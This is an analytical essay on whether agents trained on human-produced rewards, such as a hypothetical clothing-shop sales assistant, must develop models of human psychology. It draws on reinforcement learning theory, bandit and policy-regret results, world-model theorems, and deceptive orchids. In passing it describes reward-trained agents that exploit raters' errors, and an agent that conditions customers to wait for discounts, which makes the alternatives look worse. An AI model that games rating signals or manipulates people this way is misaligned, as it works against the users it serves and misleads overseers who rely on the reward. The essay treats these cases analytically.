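# Does Maximizing Human-Produced Rewards Require a Model of Human Psychology?

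## The question, and four things a model of psychology can mean

Some AI systems learn by trial and error to raise a number that people produce by reacting to them. Take an assistant program on the website of a shop that sells outdoor clothing. It answers questions, recommends jackets and sometimes offers a discount code, and it gets one point for every sale. Nobody explains to it why people buy. After millions of visits, it sells much more than it did at the start. It may now contain a model of its customers, including what they want and what they believe about jackets. Or it may contain only a great many links such as "visitors who linger over the size chart tend to buy if the shop offers free returns". Engineers could deliberately build a model of people into the program, but it is harder to say whether one must develop if they don't.

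The answer depends on what "model" and "requires" mean, and people use both words loosely. It helps to see how this kind of program learns before defining them.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies trial-and-error learning. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, likens it to operant conditioning in psychology, in which rewards reinforce the actions that lead to them and the learner stops repeating the rest. The program that learns is the *agent*. At each step it receives an observation (which pages the visitor has opened, what she has typed), takes an *action* (show a discount code, show other buyers' reviews, stay silent) and gets a *reward*, which is a number. Its *policy* is the rule, learned or given, that it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed.

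What counts is the sum of rewards over time, the *return*. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and so on. Lecture slides from UT Austin characterize reinforcement learning as the attempt to find a policy that maximizes the *expected* return, where the expectation runs over the starting states and over the ways one state leads to the next. In the shop, the starting state includes whoever happens to arrive, and the step to the next state is mostly that person's reaction. So human psychology is already part of the problem, because it is part of the environment. Whether any of it ends up in the agent is a separate matter.

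*Regret* measures how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy. Suppose, for illustration, that half the visitors are bargain hunters and half are worriers, who fear buying the wrong jacket. When shown a discount code, 30% of the bargain hunters and 10% of the worriers buy. When shown a page of reviews, 6% of the bargain hunters and 24% of the worriers buy. An agent that shows everybody the code makes 20 sales per 100 visitors, and one that shows everybody the reviews makes 15. An agent that shows bargain hunters the code and worriers the reviews makes 27. If visitors' behaviour reveals which group they belong to, 27 is the best possible score, and the agent that shows everybody the code has a regret of 7 sales per 100 visitors. If nothing the agent observes separates the groups, no policy can beat 20, and the same agent has no regret.

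Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, divides an agent into four parts in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A perception component works out the current situation, and a policy picks an action. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. A transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. In Sutton's chess example of a value function, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. In the shop, the estimated chance of a sale rises when a visitor puts a jacket in her basket. That rise reinforces whatever the assistant had just done, well before any money arrives.

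In *model-free learning*, the agent learns directly from reward which actions work well, without a transition model, so no component is designed or trained to predict what the environment will do. *Model-based learning* includes such a component, which the agent can use to simulate actions before taking them. The label "model-free" describes only how engineers set up the training. A network that learned from sales alone might still have come to encode a good deal about how customers react. An *implicit model* is one that arises in this way, inside a trained system where nobody designed or trained any part to be a model.

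### Numbers that people produce

A *human-produced reward signal* is a number that engineers use to train an agent and that depends on how people react to the agent's actions. These signals differ in the steps between the action and the number.

When the reward is a sale or a click, it depends on a person's decision. To buy the jacket, the visitor has to notice the assistant's message, understand it, believe it, and want the jacket more than the money. The agent receives only a 1 or a 0, and a 0 looks the same whether the visitor disliked the jacket or her doorbell rang.

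Ratings and approval, which developers of language models rely on heavily, depend on a person making a judgement and reporting it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method emerged for domains where it is hard to design a reward function directly, and that human preferences are both what developers try to model and the source of the training data. In one common arrangement, developers train a model of human reactions that is separate from the agent and supplies its reward. Human judgements can also be wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls the second game of the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which expert commentators thought the program's 37th move was a mistake, but it later proved key to the win. Kahn points out that human raters might have given such a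 move a thumbs-down. An agent that learns from ratings earns the most reward by matching the raters' idea of a good move, even when the raters are wrong.

Wellbeing measures (hours of sleep, daily activity, resting heart rate, reported mood) depend on the longest chain of events. The user has to read the advice, accept it and follow it for weeks. Then her body has to respond, while a new baby or a bout of flu can affect the same measures. Reported mood adds a further step, because she has to assess her mood, rate it and be willing to report it honestly. Much of what an agent would need here is physiology, but good physiological advice doesn't help someone who ignores it, so compliance, which is a psychological matter, limits how much the advice can achieve.

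### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Signals of all these kinds appear in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint of a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. Silver had helped create AlphaGo and several of its successors at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would come to learn mostly from their own interaction with the world, in streams lasting months or years, and that this experience would eventually dwarf the human data used to train today's systems.

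Their central idea is the *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the environment itself. They contrast it with what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores a proposed recipe or treatment before anybody has tried it. They argue that an agent trained on prejudgement can improve only so far, because it cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Their long list of possible grounded signals includes energy consumption and climate metrics as well as sales, visits, likes, income, pleasure and pain.

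Grounded rewards can therefore come from people. Silver and Sutton say an agent could learn from a user's reports of whether a cake tasted good, how tired exercise left her or how bad her headache is. In a footnote they add that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human interaction is part of that experience. Human ratings can be grounded or not, since an eater's score for a cake is grounded but an expert's score for its recipe is prejudgement.

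Users also help set the reward at a higher level. Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. For a user who asks to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and for one who asks for help with Spanish, it might be based on exam results. Users would then report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust how the reward function selects and combines signals. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization on two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals underneath. An agent whose immediate reward is a heart rate is therefore still part of a system that, as a whole, maximizes a human reaction.

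The proposal offers a model of the user as an option. Silver and Sutton write that one possible way to ground an agent's thinking is to build a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions. Their example is a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a local gym or a health podcast. Its world model might predict how the user's heart rate or sleep would change afterwards, and what she would say in later conversations. Such an agent has a model of its user because engineers gave it a component for that purpose, so we would learn little from its success about whether agents develop such a model on their own. In a less specific discussion of safety, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could recognize when its behaviour causes concern, dissatisfaction or distress, and change course. That might require some grasp of what distress is, but it might equally require only a learned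 link between certain words and a drop in reward.

The world-model part is still largely a plan. In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton says nobody in the field has yet both learned a model and planned with it. Javed, Sutton's co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered for itself. Taken literally, Sutton's original claim is too strong, since MuZero, a game-playing program Silver worked on, learned a model and planned with it for board games and Atari.

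The 2025 chapter is milder than some of what followed on whether such agents should start from human data. Its main example, the mathematics program AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through its own practice. Silver has since emphasized independence. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying the knowledge humans already have does not really answer AI's deepest question, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by his investors Huang and Lin, describes its planned system with the words "No pre-training. No imitation." That wording is the investors', and Kahn's similar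 statement that AI will have to discard human knowledge paraphrases the view of "purists such as Silver." The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and was still filling its senior posts in September.

Sutton's position has softened more in tone than in content. He conceded to Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but added that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. In the Sequoia interview, he said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that it should work together with learning, but repeated that in practice the two have worked against each other. His main objection there was that a language model's weights stop changing once people start using it.

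This dispute affects what any experiment can show. Before a language model receives its first reward, it has already been trained on an enormous quantity of text in which people explain themselves and each other. If an agent built on one contains a model of human psychology, the reward may have played no part in producing it. Sutton would dispute the premise. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't adjust when something unexpected happens. The claim about adjustment is fair for a model with fixed weights, but the distinction between what a person would say and what will happen is odd for a sales assistant, because much of what happens in a sale is what the customer says.

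### Four levels of model

Sutton does think agents must learn about particular people. He stressed to Patel the idiosyncrasies of the people an agent works with, and what they like as opposed to what average people like. In the Sequoia interview, he said that an intelligent assistant "has to know what you want". The shop's assistant could fit that description in at least four very different ways.

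The least demanding of the four is a *response regularity* (level 1), a learned link between a situation, an action and the usual human reaction, with nothing stored about the person. The policy "If the visitor has sorted the jackets by price, show the code; otherwise show reviews" is made of such links. If bargain hunters always sort by price and worriers never do, this policy makes the full 27 sales per 100 visitors and so has zero regret, even though it contains no psychology.

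Suppose a visitor sorts by price on Monday and returns on Thursday, straight to the page of one jacket. Nothing on Thursday's screen marks her as a bargain hunter, so the agent can treat her as one only if it has kept some information from Monday. A *user-type representation* (level 2) is an internal state that differs between kinds of people who call for different actions. It need not correspond to any category a psychologist would recognize. It could be a single number in the network's memory, high for some visitors and low for others, with no information about what she will do next. The boundary with level 1 is blurry, because when two visitors' screens differ, some activity inside the network will differ too. The notion is therefore useful mainly where the agent must remember clues or combine several weak ones.

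A *predictive response model* (level 3) is internal information that can be used to predict, several steps ahead, how people will react to various actions. Suppose a regular customer buys on 20% of her visits when the assistant leaves her alone. A discount code raises today's chance to 30%, but it also teaches her to wait for codes, so the chance falls to 10% on each of her next three visits. Over four visits, expected sales are 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 with the code and 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 without it. This counts later sales as much as today's (γ = 1). If the shop sets γ to 0, only today's sale counts, and sending the code is better. An agent with a predictive response model has the information that she will start waiting for codes. A model-free agent with a good value function can make the same correct choice from only the two totals, 0.6 and 0.8. But if the shop changes the goal to getting her back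 within a week, whether or not she buys, the totals no longer help, while predictions of her behavior still do.

The *mental-state model* (level 4) is a predictive response model that is organized around beliefs, desires, emotions or similar states and transfers to new situations. Suppose a fault on the website labels a jacket as sold out when forty are in the warehouse. No visitor has faced this fault before, so no record of past reactions covers it. An agent that represents the visitor as *wanting* the jacket and *believing* it unavailable can work out that she is about to leave and that one sentence of correction will stop her. A predictive response model organized differently, for instance around the statistics of mouse movements, could forecast ordinary visits just as accurately but be no help here.

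Every mental-state model is also a predictive response model, but not vice versa, and a user-type representation need not predict anything. An agent can be at different levels in different cases. It might track regular customers in detail and treat first-time visitors by rote. Silver and Sutton's examples also differ in level. The health assistant with a world model is at level 3 by design. Their language tutor, which identifies gaps in a student's knowledge, sounds like level 4, because a gap in knowledge is a fact about somebody's mind, though a running tally of exam mistakes might serve the same purpose. An implicit model can be at level 2, 3 or 4, but a bare response regularity does not count as one.

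### What "requires" can mean

The claim that maximizing sales requires a model of psychology is false if it means that such a model is logically necessary for *any* score. An agent that shows everybody the code makes 20 sales per 100 visitors and needs none of the four levels. It doesn't even need a learned regularity, since an engineer could have written its one rule by hand.

The claim is more interesting when it is about performance above some threshold. In the made-up shop, any policy that treats the two groups alike makes at most 20 sales per 100 visitors, and tossing a coin between code and reviews only lowers that figure. So an agent that makes 21 must be treating the groups differently. If the clue that separates them appears on Monday and the choice is made on Thursday, the agent must carry over something that differs between the groups, which is a user-type representation. Level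 2 is therefore necessary for a regret below 7 in this version of the shop. The same reasoning doesn't show that levels 3 and 4 are necessary, because a lookup from two remembered types to two actions already reaches the maximum. Showing that they are necessary would take a richer set of tasks. Some theorems link low regret on such tasks to predictive models, but their assumptions need checking wherever people are the environment.

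No argument from necessity can settle the further question of what training tends to produce. Training might yield a model of people that the task doesn't require, or fail to yield one that would have helped. *Reward is enough* (Silver 2021), a well-known statement of the optimistic view, suggests that different forms of intelligence may arise from maximizing different rewards in different environments, as with echolocation in bats or tool use in chimpanzees. Silver and Sutton, two of its four authors, cite the idea in their 2025 chapter and explain that even a simple goal in a complex environment may often require a wide variety of skills. They add that these environments may include human interaction and rewards based on human feedback. On that view, a sales assistant in a varied enough shop should pick up whatever understanding of customers is needed to make sales.

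Sutton's remarks to Patel point the other way. He said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, will find a solution to the problems the network has seen, but that nothing in it favours a solution that generalizes well over one that generalizes badly. If only one solution exists, training finds it. The two positions are compatible if a rich enough environment leaves only one workable solution, but it is doubtful that the sales assistant's environment does. A mental-state model differs from its rivals in how it transfers to new situations, and on Sutton's account training does not favour that kind of transfer as long as the assistant can sell just as many jackets using some simpler set of regularities.

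## The case that statistical regularities are enough

Reward training strengthens whatever behavior has been rewarded, regardless of why it worked. If visitors buy more when the page has a green button, the agent will learn to show green buttons. The training is the same whether green reassures people or just makes the button easier to find, because the sales are the same. An agent might contain a correct theory of why green works, but the theory would increase its reward only if it led to sales that the habit alone would miss.

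The procedure therefore keeps whatever scores well, and none of its steps depends on why people respond as they do. Response regularities (level 1) can be enough if there are tasks in which an agent with nothing above level 1 earns most of the available reward, and such tasks are easy to find.

### Choosing among three pages

Suppose a shop has three designs for its front page. Unknown to the shop, design A sells to 2.0% of visitors, B to 2.5% and C to 3.0%. The shop shows each design to a random share of visitors and counts the sales. The hard part is telling B from C, and the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of visitors that each design needs:

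n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two designs are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.025 and p₂ = 0.03, n is about 16,800.

Showing A to 16,800 people loses 168 sales compared with showing them C, and showing B to another 16,800 loses 84. If everybody else then sees C, the shop has lost about 250 sales, less than 1% of the 30,000 it would have made if all million visitors had seen C. The 80% figure also understates the test's reliability, because a shop that simply adopts whichever version sold best in the test will wrongly pick B only about once in 400 tests. That mistake would lose about 4,700 more sales, so the risk of it adds about 12 sales to the expected loss.

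During the test, the shop's program stores six numbers: a count of visitors and a count of sales for each of the three designs. Afterwards it needs only the letter of the chosen design, C. It stores nothing about any customer, and it would work just as well if the visitors were not human.

### What bandit algorithms guarantee

A fixed test is wasteful because it keeps showing design A long after A has fallen behind. *Bandit algorithms* move visitors towards the better designs as results come in. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the basic problem as an agent in a room with several of these machines. In the shop, each design is a machine (or "arm") and each visit is one pull.

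UCB1, one of the best-known of these algorithms, scores every design and shows the next visitor the highest-scoring one. The score is the design's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of visitors so far and n is the number who have seen that design. The bonus is large for a design that few people have seen, so UCB1 keeps trying every design but shows the poor ones less and less often. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. According to the survey, this result requires rewards to be bounded but doesn't otherwise constrain their distributions. The shop meets this requirement because its reward is 0 or 1 per visit.

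The guarantee depends on only weak assumptions about people. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) defines the setting as one where each arm's rewards are drawn independently from an unknown but fixed distribution. So visitors' tastes must not change over time, and one visitor's purchase must not influence the next visitor's.

At the scale of this shop, the guarantee is also very weak. The bound that Auer and colleagues proved for UCB1 in 2002 is roughly 8 ln T / Δ for each inferior arm, where T is the number of rounds and Δ is the arm's gap to the best one. For a million visitors, the total bound is about 33,000 lost sales, while showing everybody the worst design would lose only 10,000. The guarantee becomes impressive with a billion visitors, where the bound is about 50,000 out of 30 million possible sales.

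Other bandit algorithms don't need even these assumptions. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) treats the *adversarial* case, in which the rewards may follow any pattern, including one an opponent has picked to hurt the player. An algorithm called Exp3 chooses at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have given high rewards, so that no opponent can be sure of its next choice. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) note in *The best of both worlds* that its worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote an explicit bound of √(7Tk ln k) for k arms and T rounds. For three designs and a million visitors, the bound is about 4,800 sales. The shop would get at least 84% of what the best design could have earned, even if fashions changed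 daily and visitors copied one another.

These results strongly support the argument, but they guarantee only that the shop will do nearly as well as the best *single* design, which is an undemanding benchmark. Suppose the visitors fall into two equal groups, and C sells to 5% of the first and 1% of the second, while A sells to none of the first and 4% of the second. The overall rates are still 3% and 2%, but an agent that could tell the groups apart would make 45,000 sales per million visitors. A shop that falls only 250 sales short of the best single design is therefore missing another 15,000. As with the bargain hunters and worriers, the shop can stay at level 1 if a clue to the visitor's group is visible on the spot, for instance by running one bandit for phones and another for laptops, but not if the clue comes from an earlier visit.

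### Customers who react to the past

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) contrasts weather prediction, where the learner's forecasts don't affect the weather, with competition in the stock market, where other traders react to what the learner does. Regular customers are more like the traders because they also react to the learner.

Arora and colleagues show that this undermines the usual meaning of regret. Let f_t be the loss on round t, which may depend on everything the agent has done so far. Write X₁, X₂, … for the agent's actions and y for the best constant alternative. Then

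ordinary regret = Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)

policy regret = Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret compares each action with an alternative while holding the agent's history fixed. Policy regret also accounts for how people would have behaved if the agent had taken the alternative all along.

An agent can have low ordinary regret but high policy regret. In the earlier example, the regular customer who learns to wait for discount codes has a 20% chance of buying if she never gets a code, a 30% chance on the day she gets one, and a 10% chance on each of the next three visits. Suppose that sending a new code during those three visits raises the chance to 15%. An agent that always sends codes then sells to her on about 15% of visits. It has no ordinary regret, because she is already waiting for a code on any given visit and withholding it would lower the chance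 to 10%. But an agent that never sent codes would sell on 20% of visits, so the policy regret is about 5 sales per 100 visits. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can get low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. This agent does so by teaching the customer to wait for codes, which makes her less likely to buy when it withholds one.

The agent can escape without a predictive response model (level 3) if people's reactions depend only on the last m actions. It can hold each action fixed for a batch of more than m rounds and treat the batch's average as a single reward. In the example, a batch of 30 visits with codes, following a batch without them, averages 15.5%. A batch of 30 visits without codes, following a batch with them, averages 19%, because the old habit lowers the reward on only the first three visits. An ordinary bandit algorithm that receives these two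 averages will stop sending codes, even though it has no representation of waiting or expectation.

Arora and colleagues prove that this batching works in general, even if the agent does not know m, but it is slower. With a fixed number of arms, the bound on policy regret grows like T^(2/3), while ordinary regret grows like √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 over a million rounds. The method also finds only the best *constant* treatment, so it would never discover a policy of sending a code only when a customer is about to give up on the shop.

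If customers never forget, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof uses an opponent that sets every later loss according to the player's first action, like a customer who takes offence at the first message and never buys again. The theorem covers every possible player, including one that models customers, so it does not favour agents that understand people. An agent would have to know what offends people before meeting any customers, because their rewards would come too late to teach it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still calls ordinary regret inadequate against opponents who adapt, and treats policy regret as the natural benchmark.

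### Agents that are optimal one step ahead

The difficulty disappears when only the next step matters. For that case, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that directly supports the argument. The paper describes an environment by its *transition probabilities*, which give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In the shop, for example, showing C to a new visitor has a 3% chance of leading to the state "has bought".

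In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues consider an *optimal myopic agent*. Given any set of target states, this agent picks the action most likely to reach that set on the next step. It is more versatile than a seller, since it can also aim for a newsletter sign-up or a click on the help page. They prove that its policy nevertheless gives no information about the size of any transition probability. The tightest error bound derivable from the policy is 1, which is useless because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1.

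The proof starts with the agent's policy written as a table that lists a best action for every combination of current state and target set. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every action ties for best, so any table is optimal, including the agent's. The probability of a given transition would be the same for every action in that world, but it could be anything from 0 to 1. For example, the entry "to get a sale, show C" is optimal in the real shop, where C sells to 3% of visitors, but it is also optimal in a shop where all three designs sell to 90%, so someone who has only the table cannot tell the two shops apart.

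The construction relies on ties, which may seem contrived. In the real shop the designs differ, and anyone who knows the agent is optimal can infer that C sells at least as well as A and B. The policy therefore contains an ordering of the actions, but that ordering is only a response regularity. The theorem is also limited to what the *policy* determines, and an agent may store more than that. For example, the shop's counters held a good estimate of the 3% during the test. The theorem shows only that an optimal myopic agent can do without such estimates.

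A one-shot sale comes close to this case. A visitor sees one page, buys or leaves, and never returns, so the whole reward depends on the next step. The same is true for an agent with regular customers if its discount factor γ is 0. A conversation of ten messages doesn't fit this case, and for agents that reliably achieve long sequences of goals, the same paper's main theorem supports the opposite conclusion. Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, so it has no bearing on whether an agent must remember which type of customer it is dealing with (level 2).

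Hidden states may offer the argument some further support. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the main theorem to agents that cannot see everything, but only if their goals refer to the true states of the world. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, most clearly when all states look the same to it. An agent observes sales, clicks and star ratings, so a reward for five stars does not refer to a hidden state, as a reward for the customer's actual satisfaction would. This supports the argument only in principle, because a sales assistant observes a great deal about its customers, and Cifuentes leaves open how much of the world an optimal agent must know in such intermediate cases.

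### Models that can be wrong about people

Even an agent that does predict its customers several steps ahead may get their psychology wrong at no cost. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an error in a model matters. Agents that plan with a model usually rely on the *Bellman update*, which estimates the worth of a state *s* by looking one step ahead:

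T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, v assigns a value to each state, and E averages over the actions policy π might take and their outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same result in every such update.

Suppose a message leaves half of a shop's visitors keen, with a 30% chance of buying later, and the other half bored, with a 10% chance. A model in which the message leaves everyone lukewarm, with a 20% chance, is wrong about every visitor. But the average chance of buying is 20% either way, so the update is the same, and an agent that uses the wrong model will still value the message correctly. The error starts to matter if the shop begins to reward something else, such as reviews. If only keen visitors write reviews, the true model predicts some reviews and the lukewarm model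 predicts none.

Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding a policy or function can shrink the set of value-equivalent models but never enlarge it. With as many independent policies as there are actions, and as many independent functions as there are states, the only model left is the one with the true transition probabilities. This seems to weaken the argument, since a demanding enough set of tasks would force the agent's model to be right about everything.

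A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), removes most of the worry for an agent with a single fixed reward. It considers models that correctly predict the long-run reward of every possible policy. Many different models usually pass even this test, and a plan that is optimal in any one of them is also optimal in the real environment. If a feature of the state never affects reward under any policy, the model can be wrong about how that feature changes. For an agent rewarded for each sale, a visitor's pride in her new jacket is such a feature, unless it affects whether she returns the jacket, comes back or tells her friends.

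Experiments in the 2020 paper suggest that this freedom is useful in practice. Grimm and colleagues used a random policy to collect data in small test environments, such as a grid of four rooms and a pole balanced on a cart. They then trained models of restricted capacity either to predict what happens next as accurately as possible or to get the values right. Policies planned with the second kind of model generally did better in the real environment, especially when capacity was very limited. A small model that uses its capacity to predict everything accurately has less left for what affects reward.

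This complicates even the cases where engineers deliberately build in a model. If they trained the world model in Silver and Sutton's health assistant only to get values right, it could support excellent advice even if it described users' inner lives quite wrongly. Some errors still matter under value equivalence, however. A visitor who wrongly believes that a jacket has sold out will leave, and a model that doesn't capture this will misestimate the value of correcting her. Any psychological state that affects reward must still be reflected in the model's predictions, though not necessarily as a belief.

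### Robots and orchids

Robotics has an older version of the argument. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued that intelligent systems don't need representations if they are built step by step and tied strictly to the real world through perception and action. He divided his robots into parallel parts, each of which connected directly to the world and produced its own activity, with no central model. The robots ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Richens and colleagues summarize his position as the claim that the world is its own best model.

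For a sales assistant, that would mean the customer is her own best model. The assistant doesn't need to predict how she will take a message if it can send the message and react to what she does. This works when mistakes are easy to correct. A robot that drifts too near a desk can turn away, but an assistant that insults a customer may not get another chance to observe her. The office robot's task is also different, because it only has to avoid bumping into people, not change their minds.

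Biology has better examples of influence. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* estimates that about a third of the more than 25,000 orchid species deceive animals into pollinating them. Australia's hammer orchids do this by exploiting the mating habits of thynnine wasps. To mate, a female wasp perches on low vegetation and releases a scent, and a patrolling male picks her up and flies off with her. The hammer orchid has a hinged petal that resembles a female in size and shape, and it gives off a scent that attracts males. When a male tries to carry the petal away, the hinge swings him against the part of the flower that holds the pollen. The orchid has no nervous system, so it has no model of wasps. It produces a chemical that the males react to, and that can be enough to draw them in. *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* reports that field tests with synthetic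 compounds have confirmed the chemical basis of the deception for a growing number of orchids.

Nobody designed the orchids, so that example is not open to an objection that applies to the shop. A good designer would have used her own understanding of shoppers to draw the three pages, so one could say that the model of customers was in her head and the test merely selected among products of human psychology. In the orchids, natural selection worked on whatever variants happened to arise, and sometimes on chemistry that already existed. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, looked for alkenes, the compounds that often attract male bees to the deceptive *Ophrys* orchids, in 20 related species. They found at least traces in 18 and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* had made alkenes before the deception evolved. Neither the process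 that produced the variants nor the selection that kept the successful ones involved a theory of bees.

The analogy can show only so much about a trained agent. Selection took many generations, but software can test variants much faster, and the shop needed only about 50,000 visits to choose among its three. An agent that composes its own messages has a harder problem, because it has far more than three options. The greater difficulty for the analogy is that a lure does not adapt within its life. If a wasp hesitates, the flower can't try a different scent. A fixed web page can't adapt to a visitor either, so the analogy fits it well. A sales assistant's network weights may be just as fixed, but its next message can depend on everything the customer has said, and much of its advantage over a page comes from that.

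The orchids also deal with variety in a way the assistant can't. *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida* notes that sexually deceptive orchids frequently have only one species of pollinator, and that closely related orchids typically exploit different ones. Selection produced different flowers for different insects, so no single flower has to tell one insect from another. An assistant has to serve both bargain hunters and worriers with a single policy. Besides, the same process that produced the orchids' lures without models also produced humans, who live very differently from orchids and do model one another's minds.

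So levels 2 to 4 are not logically necessary for earning some reward. An agent can earn nearly all the available reward without them in a shop with a few fixed options, where visitors come once and all respond alike. The case for regularities does not establish how much reward an agent without them misses when its customers differ in ways it must remember, or when it has too many possible messages to test each one.

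## The case that capability forces a model of people

The sales assistants that companies want have a harder task than the shop with three pages. They write their own messages, stay in service for years and deal with regular customers, some of whom work out how the assistant behaves. Each of these differences supports an informal argument that an agent can't do well without modelling people. The arguments support different levels of modelling, and each leaves the agent some way to avoid modelling minds.

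### Too many messages to test

Suppose the assistant can choose among 1,000 messages, and there are 50 kinds of customer with different favourites. A table with an entry for every pairing of message and kind has 50,000 entries. The shop needed about 16,800 visitors per page to tell a 2.5% sales rate from a 3.0% one. If each entry needs as many, filling the table takes 50,000 × 16,800 = 840 million visitors, or 840 years for a shop with a million visitors a year. A bandit algorithm would drop weak messages early, but even if it cut the visits by nine-tenths, the testing would last 84 years.

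There are far more combinations of message and customer than the agent can try, yet it does well on most of them, so what it learns from one combination must carry over to others. It is less certain that what carries over must be psychology. The support for that claim is that reviews, size charts and free returns all appeal to worriers by calming the same fear.

But the agent may need only the features of the messages themselves. Suppose each message has or lacks each of ten ingredients, such as a discount, a mention of free returns or the customer's first name. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages. If each ingredient changes the chance of a sale by a fixed amount, whatever else the message contains, then every visitor provides evidence about all ten, because half the visitors see any given ingredient and half don't. Detecting an effect of half a percentage point takes 2 × 16,800 = 33,600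 visitors for each kind of customer, or 1.68 million for all 50 kinds. That is about 500 times fewer than the table needs. For each kind of customer, the agent learns eleven numbers, none of which represents fear: a starting rate and the effects of the ten ingredients.

The effects of real ingredients rarely just add up. A discount might spoil a message about craftsmanship, for instance. The agent can instead look for patterns across the whole table with *matrix factorization*, as many recommender systems do. This method describes each message and each kind of customer by a few hidden numbers and predicts sales from how well the two sets match. With three hidden numbers each, the agent needs 3 × (1,000 + 50) = 3,150 numbers instead of 50,000 table entries. One of the three might be high for worriers and for reassuring messages, and an engineer might label it "fear of buying the wrong jacket".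 But the agent couldn't use it to predict what a worrier does next week, or what happens in any situation outside the table. The argument from data therefore supports at most a user-type representation (level 2), and only if the agent has to infer a customer's kind from her past behaviour instead of reading it off the screen.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training a model to predict people's real replies in open conversation, where the number of possible messages has no practical limit. The model reasons in writing first, and training adjusts this reasoning to make the true reply more likely. The paper makes the bolder claim that this objective "requires implicit modeling of intent, beliefs, and social context". This is an argument for the method, not a measurement of what the model contains. The paper also cites studies in which language models track beliefs and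 desires in human-like ways, and others in which this ability is inconsistent across contexts. So a model can apparently get quite good at predicting text while still understanding minds unevenly. A sales agent's task is also easier in one respect, because it has to find a message that sells, not predict the customer's reply word for word.

### When the shop changes

Suppose 24% of worriers buy a jacket after seeing the page of reviews. Then newspapers report that many online shops fake their reviews, worriers stop believing the page, and the rate falls to 6%. An agent that has learned only that worriers tend to buy after seeing reviews will keep showing the page for a while. An agent that represents why the page worked, which is that worriers believed other buyers, could stop showing it as soon as one visitor mentioned the news in the chat.

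The general argument is that products, people and norms keep changing, and that a regularity holds only under the conditions in which the agent learned it. The reasons behind the regularity hold more widely, so an agent that performs well through many changes should represent something like those reasons. This is an argument for a mental-state model (level 4), because transfer to new situations is part of that level's definition.

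One reply is that the agent can keep learning. By the formula for comparing two proportions, telling a sales rate of 24% from one of 6% takes only about 58 visitors per group. The discount code sells to 10% of worriers, so showing reviews to 58 of them after the scandal loses about two sales. Smaller changes take longer to notice, but they also lose fewer sales per visitor. Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of adaptation. They warn that a fixed system can become maladapted to a changing world. They expect an agent that learns from experience to adjust even to the rapid social change that a pandemic might bring. They would also have the agent keep correcting its world model, if it has one, in the same way.

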